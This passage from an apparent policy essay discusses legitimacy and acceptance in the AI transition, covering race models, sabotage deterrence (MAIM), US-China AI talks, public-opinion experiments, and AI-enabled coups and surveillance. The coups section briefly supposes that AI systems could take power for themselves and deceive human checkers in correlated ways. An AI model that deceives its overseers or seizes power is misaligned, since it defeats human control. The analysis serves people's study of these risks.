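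Only four states have built nuclear weapons since 1970, too few to rule out that resentment was the deciding factor in India. Resentment has had clearer effects on inspections and disarmament treaties. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stricter inspection agreement for states to sign voluntarily. Brazil has declined to sign, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

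An AI agreement might depend on inspections even more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because software is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. The nuclear record suggests that states with no serious enemy will mostly not race, even under unfair terms, but some will refuse the extra scrutiny that would expose cheating.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of a race between teams to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than the choice of safety level does.

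A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is that if the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

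s = µ/(en)

The teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, and its last column covers the case where the teams know one another's capabilities.

| Enmity (e) | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% | 56% |
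| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% |

In one model of an AI race, more enmity, meaning how much each team dreads a rival's victory, never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the second team from overtaking it. With a capability lead of Δ and enmity of e, that level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.5 is completely safe if enmity is 0.5, but accepts a 50% risk of disaster if enmity is 1. Advocates of a democratic lead hope that being ahead will leave time for safety. In this model, the lead they need grows in proportion to enmity.

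Perceived illegitimacy could add to enmity in two ways. A government that sees a rival as a usurper may expect worse treatment if the rival wins, and may resent being ruled by it however good the treatment. Suppose that fear of mistreatment gives an enmity of 0.6 and resentment adds 0.2. With two teams that do not know their capabilities, the added resentment raises the risk of disaster from 17% to 38%. If fear accounts for only 0.2, the same resentment raises enmity to 0.4 and the risk stays at zero. In this model, perceived illegitimacy adds the most risk between states that already fear each other.

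That result is conditional, because the model takes enmity as given and does not explain its source. If fear alone puts enmity between two great powers close to 1, resentment can add little. Armstrong and his colleagues also assumed that the teams cannot sabotage one another or negotiate, and that every team feels the same enmity. But a leader might care much less about losing to a polite rival than the rival cares about losing to the leader.

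In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, inspections can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, letting them see each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a close rival hurries. Inspections would make the race safer overall only if they built enough trust to lower enmity below about 0.63. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

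### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state close to superintelligence threatens all the others, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone might die if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, rather than simply race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

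Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already the default situation, because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and rivals could interfere with the work in the meantime. Knowing this, states would hesitate to bid for dominance. They want states to agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage and how far it might escalate, to build large data centres away from cities, and to let rivals check that ordinary commercial AI services are harmless. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

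Researchers at the think tank RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that the threat would not deter anyone, since a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. They also worried that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. David Abecassis, who helped draft the halt agreement for MIRI, argued that the last steps to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Peter Wildeford and a co-author doubted that any country could pull decisively ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

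Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. They said most projections put months or years between AI systems taking over all AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Even if a state pressed ahead, the threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on protection and might push it towards less risky methods.

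The leading state's legitimacy plays almost no part in this theory. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. They think even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it let AI systems design their own successors, because the allies would also suffer if it lost control. If they are right, a democratic, well-behaved leading state would face sabotage much as a brutal one would, so the sabotage would give it no reason to become more legitimate.

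Legitimacy matters more for how people judge the sabotage. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals are defending themselves. They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a serious escalation, but they expect opinion to change as security officials come to understand the stakes.

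The standoff depends heavily on that prediction. If the country whose data centre was disabled agreed that it had gone too far, it might stop. If its leaders and voters thought they had been running a lawful business, they would probably see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack and want to retaliate. In Beetham's terms, the two sides would then have no shared belief that could justify the use of force. Agreeing on limits beforehand could create one, but would be hard while each side is racing.

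### Restraint and reassurance

Michael Mazarr, who helped write the RAND critique, has suggested doing nearly the opposite. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that a doctrine under which states stand ready to strike first would reverse that logic. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

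His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would use new capabilities with visible restraint, so that they did not appear to want to subjugate anyone. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, each would make its society and its AI infrastructure harder to damage, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending the infrastructure.

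Legitimacy matters more here than in MAIM because Mazarr's proposal depends on persuading a rival that the leader will not abuse its position. Ikenberry thought leading states had used institutions to give other states this reassurance. Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little. Two of his other measures could also undermine the reassurance. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard hardened data centres as a sign that a state is preparing a bid for dominance, and two countries that are each determined not to fall behind will probably race.

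The disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would shift the balance of power. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps, and much faster in some fields than others, so that neither side could ever impose total control. If he is right, a rival would have time to respond to any abuse, and a country could build trust by showing restraint. If one country could jump ahead within months, others would learn little from its past restraint about how it would behave once nobody could stop it. Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence would change his assessment.

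RAND's exercises suggest that it would matter whether officials believe a lead in AI will last. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games about how the American government might respond to the development of very powerful AI. Players who thought that whoever developed it first would keep the advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were reacting to how much time they thought they had, which is closer to Jervis's security dilemma than to a complaint about rights.

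### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to do a little of what Mazarr recommends, while continuing to race. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held another dialogue, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

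Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and both governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council wrote "AI". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that neither should have illusions about their differences.

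On 19 November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control.

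In a change of position, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He is due to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The race continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

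Two governments that fear accidents and each other's strength would behave this way whether or not either accepted the other's right to lead. An incident channel doesn't require that acceptance, since the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline during the Cold War. It might lower enmity a little if each side learns that the other reports its accidents honestly. A halt would require far more trust than anything the two governments have agreed to so far.

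Other countries are not part of these talks. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". At the same briefing, he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If the two powers eventually agree on limits for everyone, other governments will face terms as unequal as those of the nuclear treaty. Most would probably accept them because they lack the means to race, but they could be slow to admit inspectors.

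### When a rival exploits distrust at home

Rivals could also take advantage of a steering actor's lack of legitimacy among its own citizens. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China ran an online influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about its safety. The campaign then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

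Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and attack, and could not settle on a response in time. They found the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses inadequate. State and local officials might be the first to face the campaign, without clear communication from federal agencies. The players thought China's messages succeeded, despite being unconvincing, because their recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND recommends treating public trust as a matter of national security, for instance by retraining workers and getting AI companies to make credible safety commitments.

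MAIM leaves out the role of legitimacy in rivalry between states. A government whose own citizens accept its AI programme would be harder to disrupt from abroad, however much foreign governments feared the programme. This link between public acceptance and security could also tempt officials to treat ordinary protesters as enemy agents.

RAND's scenario already included the Chinese campaign and its escalation, and everyone played an American official, so the games did not test whether China would take the risk or whether distrust would make the campaign work. The explanation of why the messages succeeded is the players' opinion. Running the game seven times makes it less likely that one unusual group produced the findings, but all seven groups faced the same basic scenario. The games are better evidence of how officials would respond, since real officials might well be just as slow as the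 players to tell a protest from an attack.

Having someone play the rival would help only partly. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report on a simulated conflict over Taiwan, warns that Americans played the Chinese team and may have chosen as Americans would. Assigning groups to different conditions at random would be a separate improvement. CSIS did this in early 2023, when it ran the crisis games described in *Algorithmic Stability* as a randomised trial. The players, who had at least ten years' experience in national security, had different amounts of information about how far a rival had built AI into its security forces. RAND could do the same with public trust, telling some groups that the population accepted the government's AI policy and others that it did not. Comparing their decisions would show whether officials respond differently when they believe the public supports them.

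## Whether people come to accept a change that was imposed on them

Officials who face distrust at home may hope it will fade. They can argue that if very powerful AI cures diseases and makes people richer, nobody will care much how it came about, so a steering actor only has to hold out until these benefits arrive.

This reply assumes that good results earn acceptance, so a transition can recover from a bad start. The rival hypothesis is that fair procedure earns it, so people put up with losing a fair vote but go on resenting a change that was forced on them, even if they gain from it. Both could be partly true, so it matters how large each effect is and how soon it begins.

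### Procedure against outcome

The most thorough comparison comes from Sweden. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reported 27 experiments. In a typical one, people said whether they wanted their local schools to ban religious symbols. They then read that either citizens in a referendum or a group of expert administrators had decided for or against the ban, with the decision-maker chosen at random, and rated how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (complete refusal) to 1 (complete acceptance), so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

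Among 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's central station, holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised acceptance by 0.097, while getting the decision they wanted raised it by 0.397. The researchers repeated the study with 1,001 people from a randomly recruited panel of Swedish adults, this time asking about a proposed local ban on begging, then a live political controversy. A referendum raised acceptance by 0.024 compared with a decision by the local council, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.416.

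Procedure has so little effect on acceptance because it has to work in two steps. In the first experiment, the referendum raised people's rating of the process's fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness added 0.378 to acceptance, so the referendum added only about 0.108 to acceptance this way. People also judge a process by its result. In the begging experiment, getting the result they wanted raised people's rating of the process by 0.258, about twice as much as holding a referendum did. This may explain why surveys that ask people how fairly an authority treated them, as much of the research on police does, make procedure seem to matter so much.

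Some of the experiments involved real decisions. Researchers gave school classes about $290 each, which the class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or kept for a party. In a simple average of the nine experiments with real decisions, the effect on acceptance was 0.21 for outcome and 0.02 for procedure, compared with 0.39 and 0.05 in the 18 hypothetical ones. Outcome therefore mattered about half as much when the stakes were real, but procedure still mattered far less than outcome. Procedure had its largest effect in the classrooms when the experimenters made a class vote again because the experimenters themselves favoured the option that had lost. Letting the first vote stand raised acceptance by 0.135, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.249.

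Of these experiments, the classroom one comes closest to an imposed decision. In most of the others, the decision-maker had an ordinary right to decide, and the researchers compared one acceptable procedure with another. The gap between a referendum and a town council is much smaller than the gap between a ratified treaty and a laboratory that acts alone, so the experiments probably understate what a steering actor could lose by having no mandate.

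The Swedish results also support the reply less than they seem to. In them, a favourable outcome is a decision that matches what a person wanted beforehand. Nobody tested whether opponents of a ban came to accept it after it had worked well. Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence yet, so the results suggest that a decision to build it would meet resistance however fairly it was made.

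#### Where procedure counts for more

Other experiments have found that procedure matters more. Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016), in *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?*, gave Germans in an online study a set of political decisions and varied how each had been made. Participants accepted decisions made by direct vote more readily on issues that mattered to them, particularly if they disagreed with the result. The procedure made no difference on minor issues.

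Earlier survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found instead that procedure was irrelevant precisely when the issue was important to people. But Earle and Siegrist varied whether experts listened to the public before deciding, while the German study compared a popular vote with decisions by other people. Perhaps being heard is not enough for people who care about an issue, and they want to decide it themselves. Similarly, in one of the Swedish classroom experiments, letting pupils discuss the question before an expert decided it raised acceptance by a negligible 0.015.

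Consultation might work better if it shows people why others disagree with them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and displays them beside a prediction of how many people support the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people each faced a decision that went against their stated preference. Those who explored the display saw the decision as more legitimate and trusted the process more. The sample was small, and no participant had lost a job or a home because of the decision.

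Even a small effect of procedure may be worth having, because a steering actor controls its procedure but not what people want. Esaiasson and his colleagues also limited their claim to the acceptance of single decisions, and thought that fair procedures might build trust in authorities over the long term. The farmers in Grossman's experiment cooperated more with monitors they had elected, and they dealt with the same authority repeatedly, as companies would with an AI regulator.

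### Imposed policies, before and after

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-documented case of people warming to a policy that politicians forced on them. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014), the Social Democratic mayor had promised no road tolls before the 2002 election. The Social Democrats then needed the small Green party to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a trial of the charge. Opposition grew between the decision and the start of the trial in January 2006. Just before then, only 34% of people expected to vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*.

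Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and queues shortened at once. The trial ended in July, and in September 53% voted to bring the charge back. By 2011 support had reached about 70%, and no party wanted to abolish it.

Support for smoking bans followed a similar course in some countries. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before and after Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. The share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46% in about a year. These smokers now had to go outside to smoke, so non-smokers enjoying cleaner air cannot explain the rise.

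By contrast, people did not come to accept Britain's poll tax, even though its procedure was far better than Stockholm's. The Conservative government had put the tax in its 1987 election manifesto, won the election and passed the law. The tax charged most adults in an area the same amount whatever their homes were worth, which left millions of households visibly worse off. It began in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. Huge numbers of people refused to pay, a protest in London turned into a riot, and in 1991 the government announced that it would replace the tax.

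#### Why Stockholm came round

Eliasson compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found little evidence that support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew because drivers saw its benefits. At any one time, people who believed that the charge worked were more likely to support it, but those beliefs changed little over the years while support grew in every group. People also failed to notice about three-quarters of the fall in their own car trips and more than half of the change in their own attitudes.

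*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and concluded that support grew after a charge began mainly because people tend to favour whatever is already in place. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) reached the same conclusion from two postal surveys of residents of Gothenburg, Sweden, and found that none of the improvement in attitudes came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

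A third hypothesis, close to what Weber called custom, is that people get used to things. This gives an actor steering the transition some hope, because people might accept it before it brings large benefits. But it undermines the idea that later acceptance shows an imposed transition was justified. If people warm to whatever is in place, they would also warm to a ban on superintelligence, and perhaps to a harmful policy, as long as it was not too painful.

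People may accept a policy and still reject whoever imposed it. On the day Stockholm voted to keep the congestion charge, liberal and conservative majorities won both the city and national elections, and the Social Democrats, who had introduced the charge, lost power. Other issues also influenced the result.

#### Why Gothenburg did not

Gothenburg introduced its congestion charge in 2013 with the support of every established party, mainly to help pay for a large transport project. Börjesson (2017), in *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges*, reports that 57% voted against it in a referendum in September 2014. Politicians kept the charge and raised the peak rate four months later, and support then declined. Support also fell in Stockholm after a large increase in 2016. Börjesson suggests possible reasons, including a loss of trust, small effects on traffic, and a growing sense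 that the charge was just another tax.

Three things separate the two cities:

- Benefits were easier to see in Stockholm. Traffic fell by 22% there and by 12% in Gothenburg, where the faster journeys were also confined to fewer roads.
- Stockholm's charge was reversible. The city turned it off, asked voters, and the national parties had promised to follow the answer. Gothenburg's voters said no and nothing changed.
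- Fewer commuters stood to lose in Stockholm. About three-quarters of peak journeys into its centre were by public transport, compared with about a quarter of commuting in Gothenburg.

Two cities are too few to show which of these mattered most. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, a study of car owners in Gothenburg, found that paying more in charges made people less favourable, but that the perceived fairness of the charge and its expected effects mattered more. The poll tax had a proper mandate, but it also left many people worse off with no benefit that they could see. Its failure suggests that losses can defeat a policy whatever its origins.

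According to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, a clear majority in Edinburgh rejected a congestion charge before anyone had tried it, whereas in London most opposition disappeared once the charge was working. Börjesson accordingly advises governments to avoid a referendum just before introducing a charge, and ideally to hold a trial. Imposing a road charge first and asking later is defensible because a city can switch the cameras off. Doing the same with very powerful AI would be much harder to defend, since people who then voted no could not return to the world before it. A halt to AI development is easier to try out, because governments could agree to stop for three years and let the agreement lapse unless their legislatures renewed it.

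These cases probably make acceptance look more common than it is, because politicians tend to abandon the policies that would have caused the most lasting anger. Road charges and smoking bans also become stable, and a driver who pays the same toll every morning stops thinking about it. In both Swedish cities, support fell when the terms changed. A transition to very powerful AI might bring new job losses and new capabilities every few months, so there may be no stable situation for people to get used to.

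### Who should decide about AI

Most survey experiments on AI have asked which arrangements people prefer, not whether they would put up with one they had rejected. The largest, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025. They came from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice.

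People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They favored government rules over company rules, and international rules over national ones, by only about 3 points each. As in the Swedish experiments, a decision's purpose mattered more than who made it. People rated even the less popular options above the midpoint, so few respondents found any of these regulators intolerable.

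Preferences varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between companies and governments. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, Americans were indifferent, and people in the other five countries favoured international ones. An international body that enforced a halt would therefore start with the least public enthusiasm in China and the United States, the two countries whose cooperation it would most need.

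Foreign control seems to matter more than the choice between a ministry and a firm. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports experiments in Germany on support for data centres. People strongly favoured German or European operators over American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of substantial rises in electricity prices. Worries about data security could explain some of this preference. The study is still the best evidence from AI surveys that people would resist a transition run by a foreign state more than the same transition run from home, and that they might bear real costs to avoid it.

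Most Americans think oversight of the most capable AI systems is important, but they are less sure who should be in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults, taken in March and April 2025. About 78% rated the importance of oversight at 6 or more out of 10. Asked whom they would trust most to manage such systems, more people answered "none of the above" than chose any single institution. Among the institutions, partnerships between several countries or between government and business were the most popular, ahead of both the US government and private firms, even though 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more. The survey did not test how people would react if their preferred institution was not put in charge, but it suggests that no institution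 would start with majority support.

#### Sharing the benefits

A steering actor could try to buy acceptance. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in 2026 and asked those who opposed a local data centre or had no opinion how much money would win their support. The median answer was $10,000. If the answers are honest, a developer who offered that sum to each of 10,000 doubters would win over about half of them for $50 million, a tenth of the cost of the $500 million data centre approved in Indianapolis. But 22% would accept only more than $1 million, so in practice they can't be paid to agree, and they may well include the people most likely to sue or protest.

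The National Security Institute also randomly assigned Americans to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. In its summary, the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but used the data centre question to judge the AI industry. If so, paying neighbours would compensate them for noise and water use without addressing the main objection.

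Promises to share AI's wealth more widely may also do little to win acceptance. In a poll described in Fathom's *AI Governance*, Americans agreed that everyone should share in the benefits but ranked this near the bottom of their priorities. They cared more about work, and by 66% to 23% they preferred ensuring that work still provides meaning and economic security over leaving it to the market. Fathom works on AI policy and has an interest in the answers, but the finding counts against plans to replace jobs first and send people cheques later.

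### Benefits that arrive after the losses

Stockholm's congestion charge shortened traffic queues in its first week, and Ireland's smoking ban cleared the smoke from pubs overnight. The largest benefits of very powerful AI, such as new medicines and much higher incomes, could take years to reach most people, because drugs have to be tested and factories have to be built. Job losses and higher electricity bills could come sooner.

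Suppose that a transition costs someone an amount ℓ every year from the start and gives them g every year from year T onwards. Their total gains catch up with their total losses after

gT/(g − ℓ)

years. If the benefits are twice as large as the losses but begin three years later, the person breaks even after six years. If they are only a quarter larger, it takes 15. Someone whose yearly gains never exceed their losses never breaks even, however well everyone else does. People do not keep such accounts, and many would give up some income for a cure they may need one day. But an average benefit that looks overwhelming on paper could leave a lot of people worse off during the years when a steering actor most needs their cooperation.

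People already seem to notice the losses first. In Verasight's survey of 1,000 Americans, *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% said that higher energy or water prices would be on their minds if somebody proposed a data centre nearby, while 27.1% mentioned jobs. Opposition is growing as data centres are built. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults are opposed, 12 points more than in February and March 2026, although views of AI in general stayed stable. Stockholm's congestion charge also lost support before it began, so the rise does not prove that people will never accept data centres, but it does suggest that support is lowest early on.

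Widespread use of AI products has not led to acceptance so far, at least in the United States, where concern about AI has grown since 2021 as the products spread. Some of AI's benefits do come quickly, and hundreds of millions of people already use these products. Their makers could cite this as evidence that acceptance will follow.

The delay matters most for the resistance that is hardest to undo. Rival states decide whether to race or sabotage before anyone has a decisive lead, and employees decide whether to leak or report violations during a system's development, so the benefits come too late to influence either decision. If a race has already led a laboratory to skip safety tests, the public's later gratitude will not make its system safer.

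The drawbacks of an enforced halt, such as idle chips and delayed medicines, would be visible immediately, but the coalition could never show people its main benefit, which would be preventing a catastrophe. The longer the halt worked, the more people might think the danger had been exaggerated. On the other hand, a fixed limit on training is a stable rule that people can get used to, and most would never notice it in daily life.

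Paying people early would shorten their wait for the benefits of the change. A government could insure workers' incomes before automation reaches them, or make developers fund local services before construction starts, so that the benefits did not depend on a promise. A company or state that asks people to wait for their share needs their trust, and few Americans currently trust either the federal government or AI companies. Occupiers who could convince people that they would leave had more success than those who could not, and a government or company steering the AI transition would have less convincing to do if it handed something over at the start.

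## Whether AI could let rulers do without people's compliance

A steering actor has a reason to give people something at the start only if it needs their cooperation. Every ruler so far has needed it, because armies need soldiers, ministries need officials, and governments depend on their subjects' work and taxes. If AI systems could fight, administer and produce in people's place, a population might still deny a ruler's right to rule but have no way to impose consequences. This may be the most serious objection to the whole argument, because it applies even if people would resent and resist an imposed transition. The argument also assumes that the steering actor could not easily suppress them, and such AI systems could make that assumption false.

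### Arendt on power and violence

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, explained why rulers have needed people. In her sense of the word, which differs from Weber's, power exists when people act together and depends on how many do. Violence depends on tools, so a few people can use it against many. A robber with a knife gets unquestioning obedience, which no government can expect from its citizens, but has no power in Arendt's sense.

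She used this distinction to explain how revolutions succeed against far better armed governments. The state's advantage in arms had always been so large, she thought, that technical improvements made hardly any difference. In her view, the outcome depended on whether soldiers and police would use the weapons. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, arms changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals and had to win their support with concessions because he could not simply command it.

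Arendt wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting "one man with a pushbutton" destroy whomever he pleased. She kept the passage in her later book *On Violence*, and Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces that version. The passage was speculation, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Arendt herself quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones "completely obsolete" within a very few years, but more than half a century later every large army still recruits people.

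She also thought that rule by violence alone ruins the country it controls. Terror isolates people until nobody can organise anything, and she believed that Stalin's successors relaxed it because they feared it would paralyse the whole country. An automated army would not solve that problem unless the ruler also had machines to grow the food and run the factories.

### Coups that need few people

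In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe something close to Arendt's exception. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has had to win over many people, and they argue that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state or company chief could replace staff, some of whom might object to an order, with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole use of the best systems for planning, weapons design and hacking.

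Nobody has yet taken power this way, so the analysis rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Using AI in place of people would make a plot easier to hide, even if the remaining plotters were no more loyal than the people replaced. Suppose a plot requires 100 people to know about it, and each has a 5% chance of giving it away. The chance that all of them keep quiet is less than 1%. If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%.

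A ruler who already holds power needs people to produce things and pay taxes. According to 80,000 Hours' *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the notes to a podcast interview with Davidson, industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and keep up with rivals. This helped democracies flourish, and AI as capable as people at every kind of work would reverse it. For example, a strike by half of all workers would halve output if people produced everything, but would cut it by a twentieth if machines produced nine-tenths of it.

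Rulers who needed skilled people have not always given them a say. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were dictatorships with industrial economies and educated workforces. Being needed has, however, given skilled people the option of withholding their work.

A ruler who replaced people with AI would depend on the AI. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup must trust AI systems to seize power for them and cannot easily use humans to check those systems. A system with goals of its own could take power for itself. A ruler who distrusts his officers can have them watch one another, but this may not work with AI systems that share a design, because they may all fail or deceive him in the same way. A cautious ruler might therefore keep more people in their jobs than the technology required.

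### Surveillance

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and nearly twice as many informers, together roughly one person for every 60 inhabitants. Each of them could have warned a friend or left something out of a report. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could do much of their work without their cooperation.

The best evidence that AI can let rulers do without people's compliance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of almost three million government contracts with 9,267 local protests, demands and threats that appeared in the news between 2014 and 2020. Where unrest rose, the police bought more facial recognition technology in the following quarter, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would give a misleading picture of its effect on unrest.

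The economists dealt with this by using the weather, because some conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are also protesting. They compared how much unrest the same conditions produced in prefectures whose police had bought different amounts of facial recognition. Where police had bought one standard deviation more, the weather's effect was about a quarter weaker. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half, although cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result is less likely to just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

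These estimates are imprecise. Two of the four for facial recognition alone miss the usual standard of statistical significance, and even at face value, three-quarters of the weather's effect remained. Beraja and his colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also measured reported unrest, which can fall while people's opinion of their rulers stays the same or gets worse. This pattern would fit the objection, but the study cannot confirm it.

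Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new officers had desk jobs. A local government could therefore keep order with fewer patrol officers, whose loyalty it might otherwise have to worry about, but it needed analysts to interpret the AI's output. Firms that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software within two years, including products for commercial customers. Protests that fail to change a government's policy may leave it with better tools for stopping later ones.

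Surveillance works partly by making it riskier to be among the first to join a protest. Most discontent already fails to become organised resistance because people wait for one another to act, so a modest increase in that risk could prevent a large movement.

### Automated force

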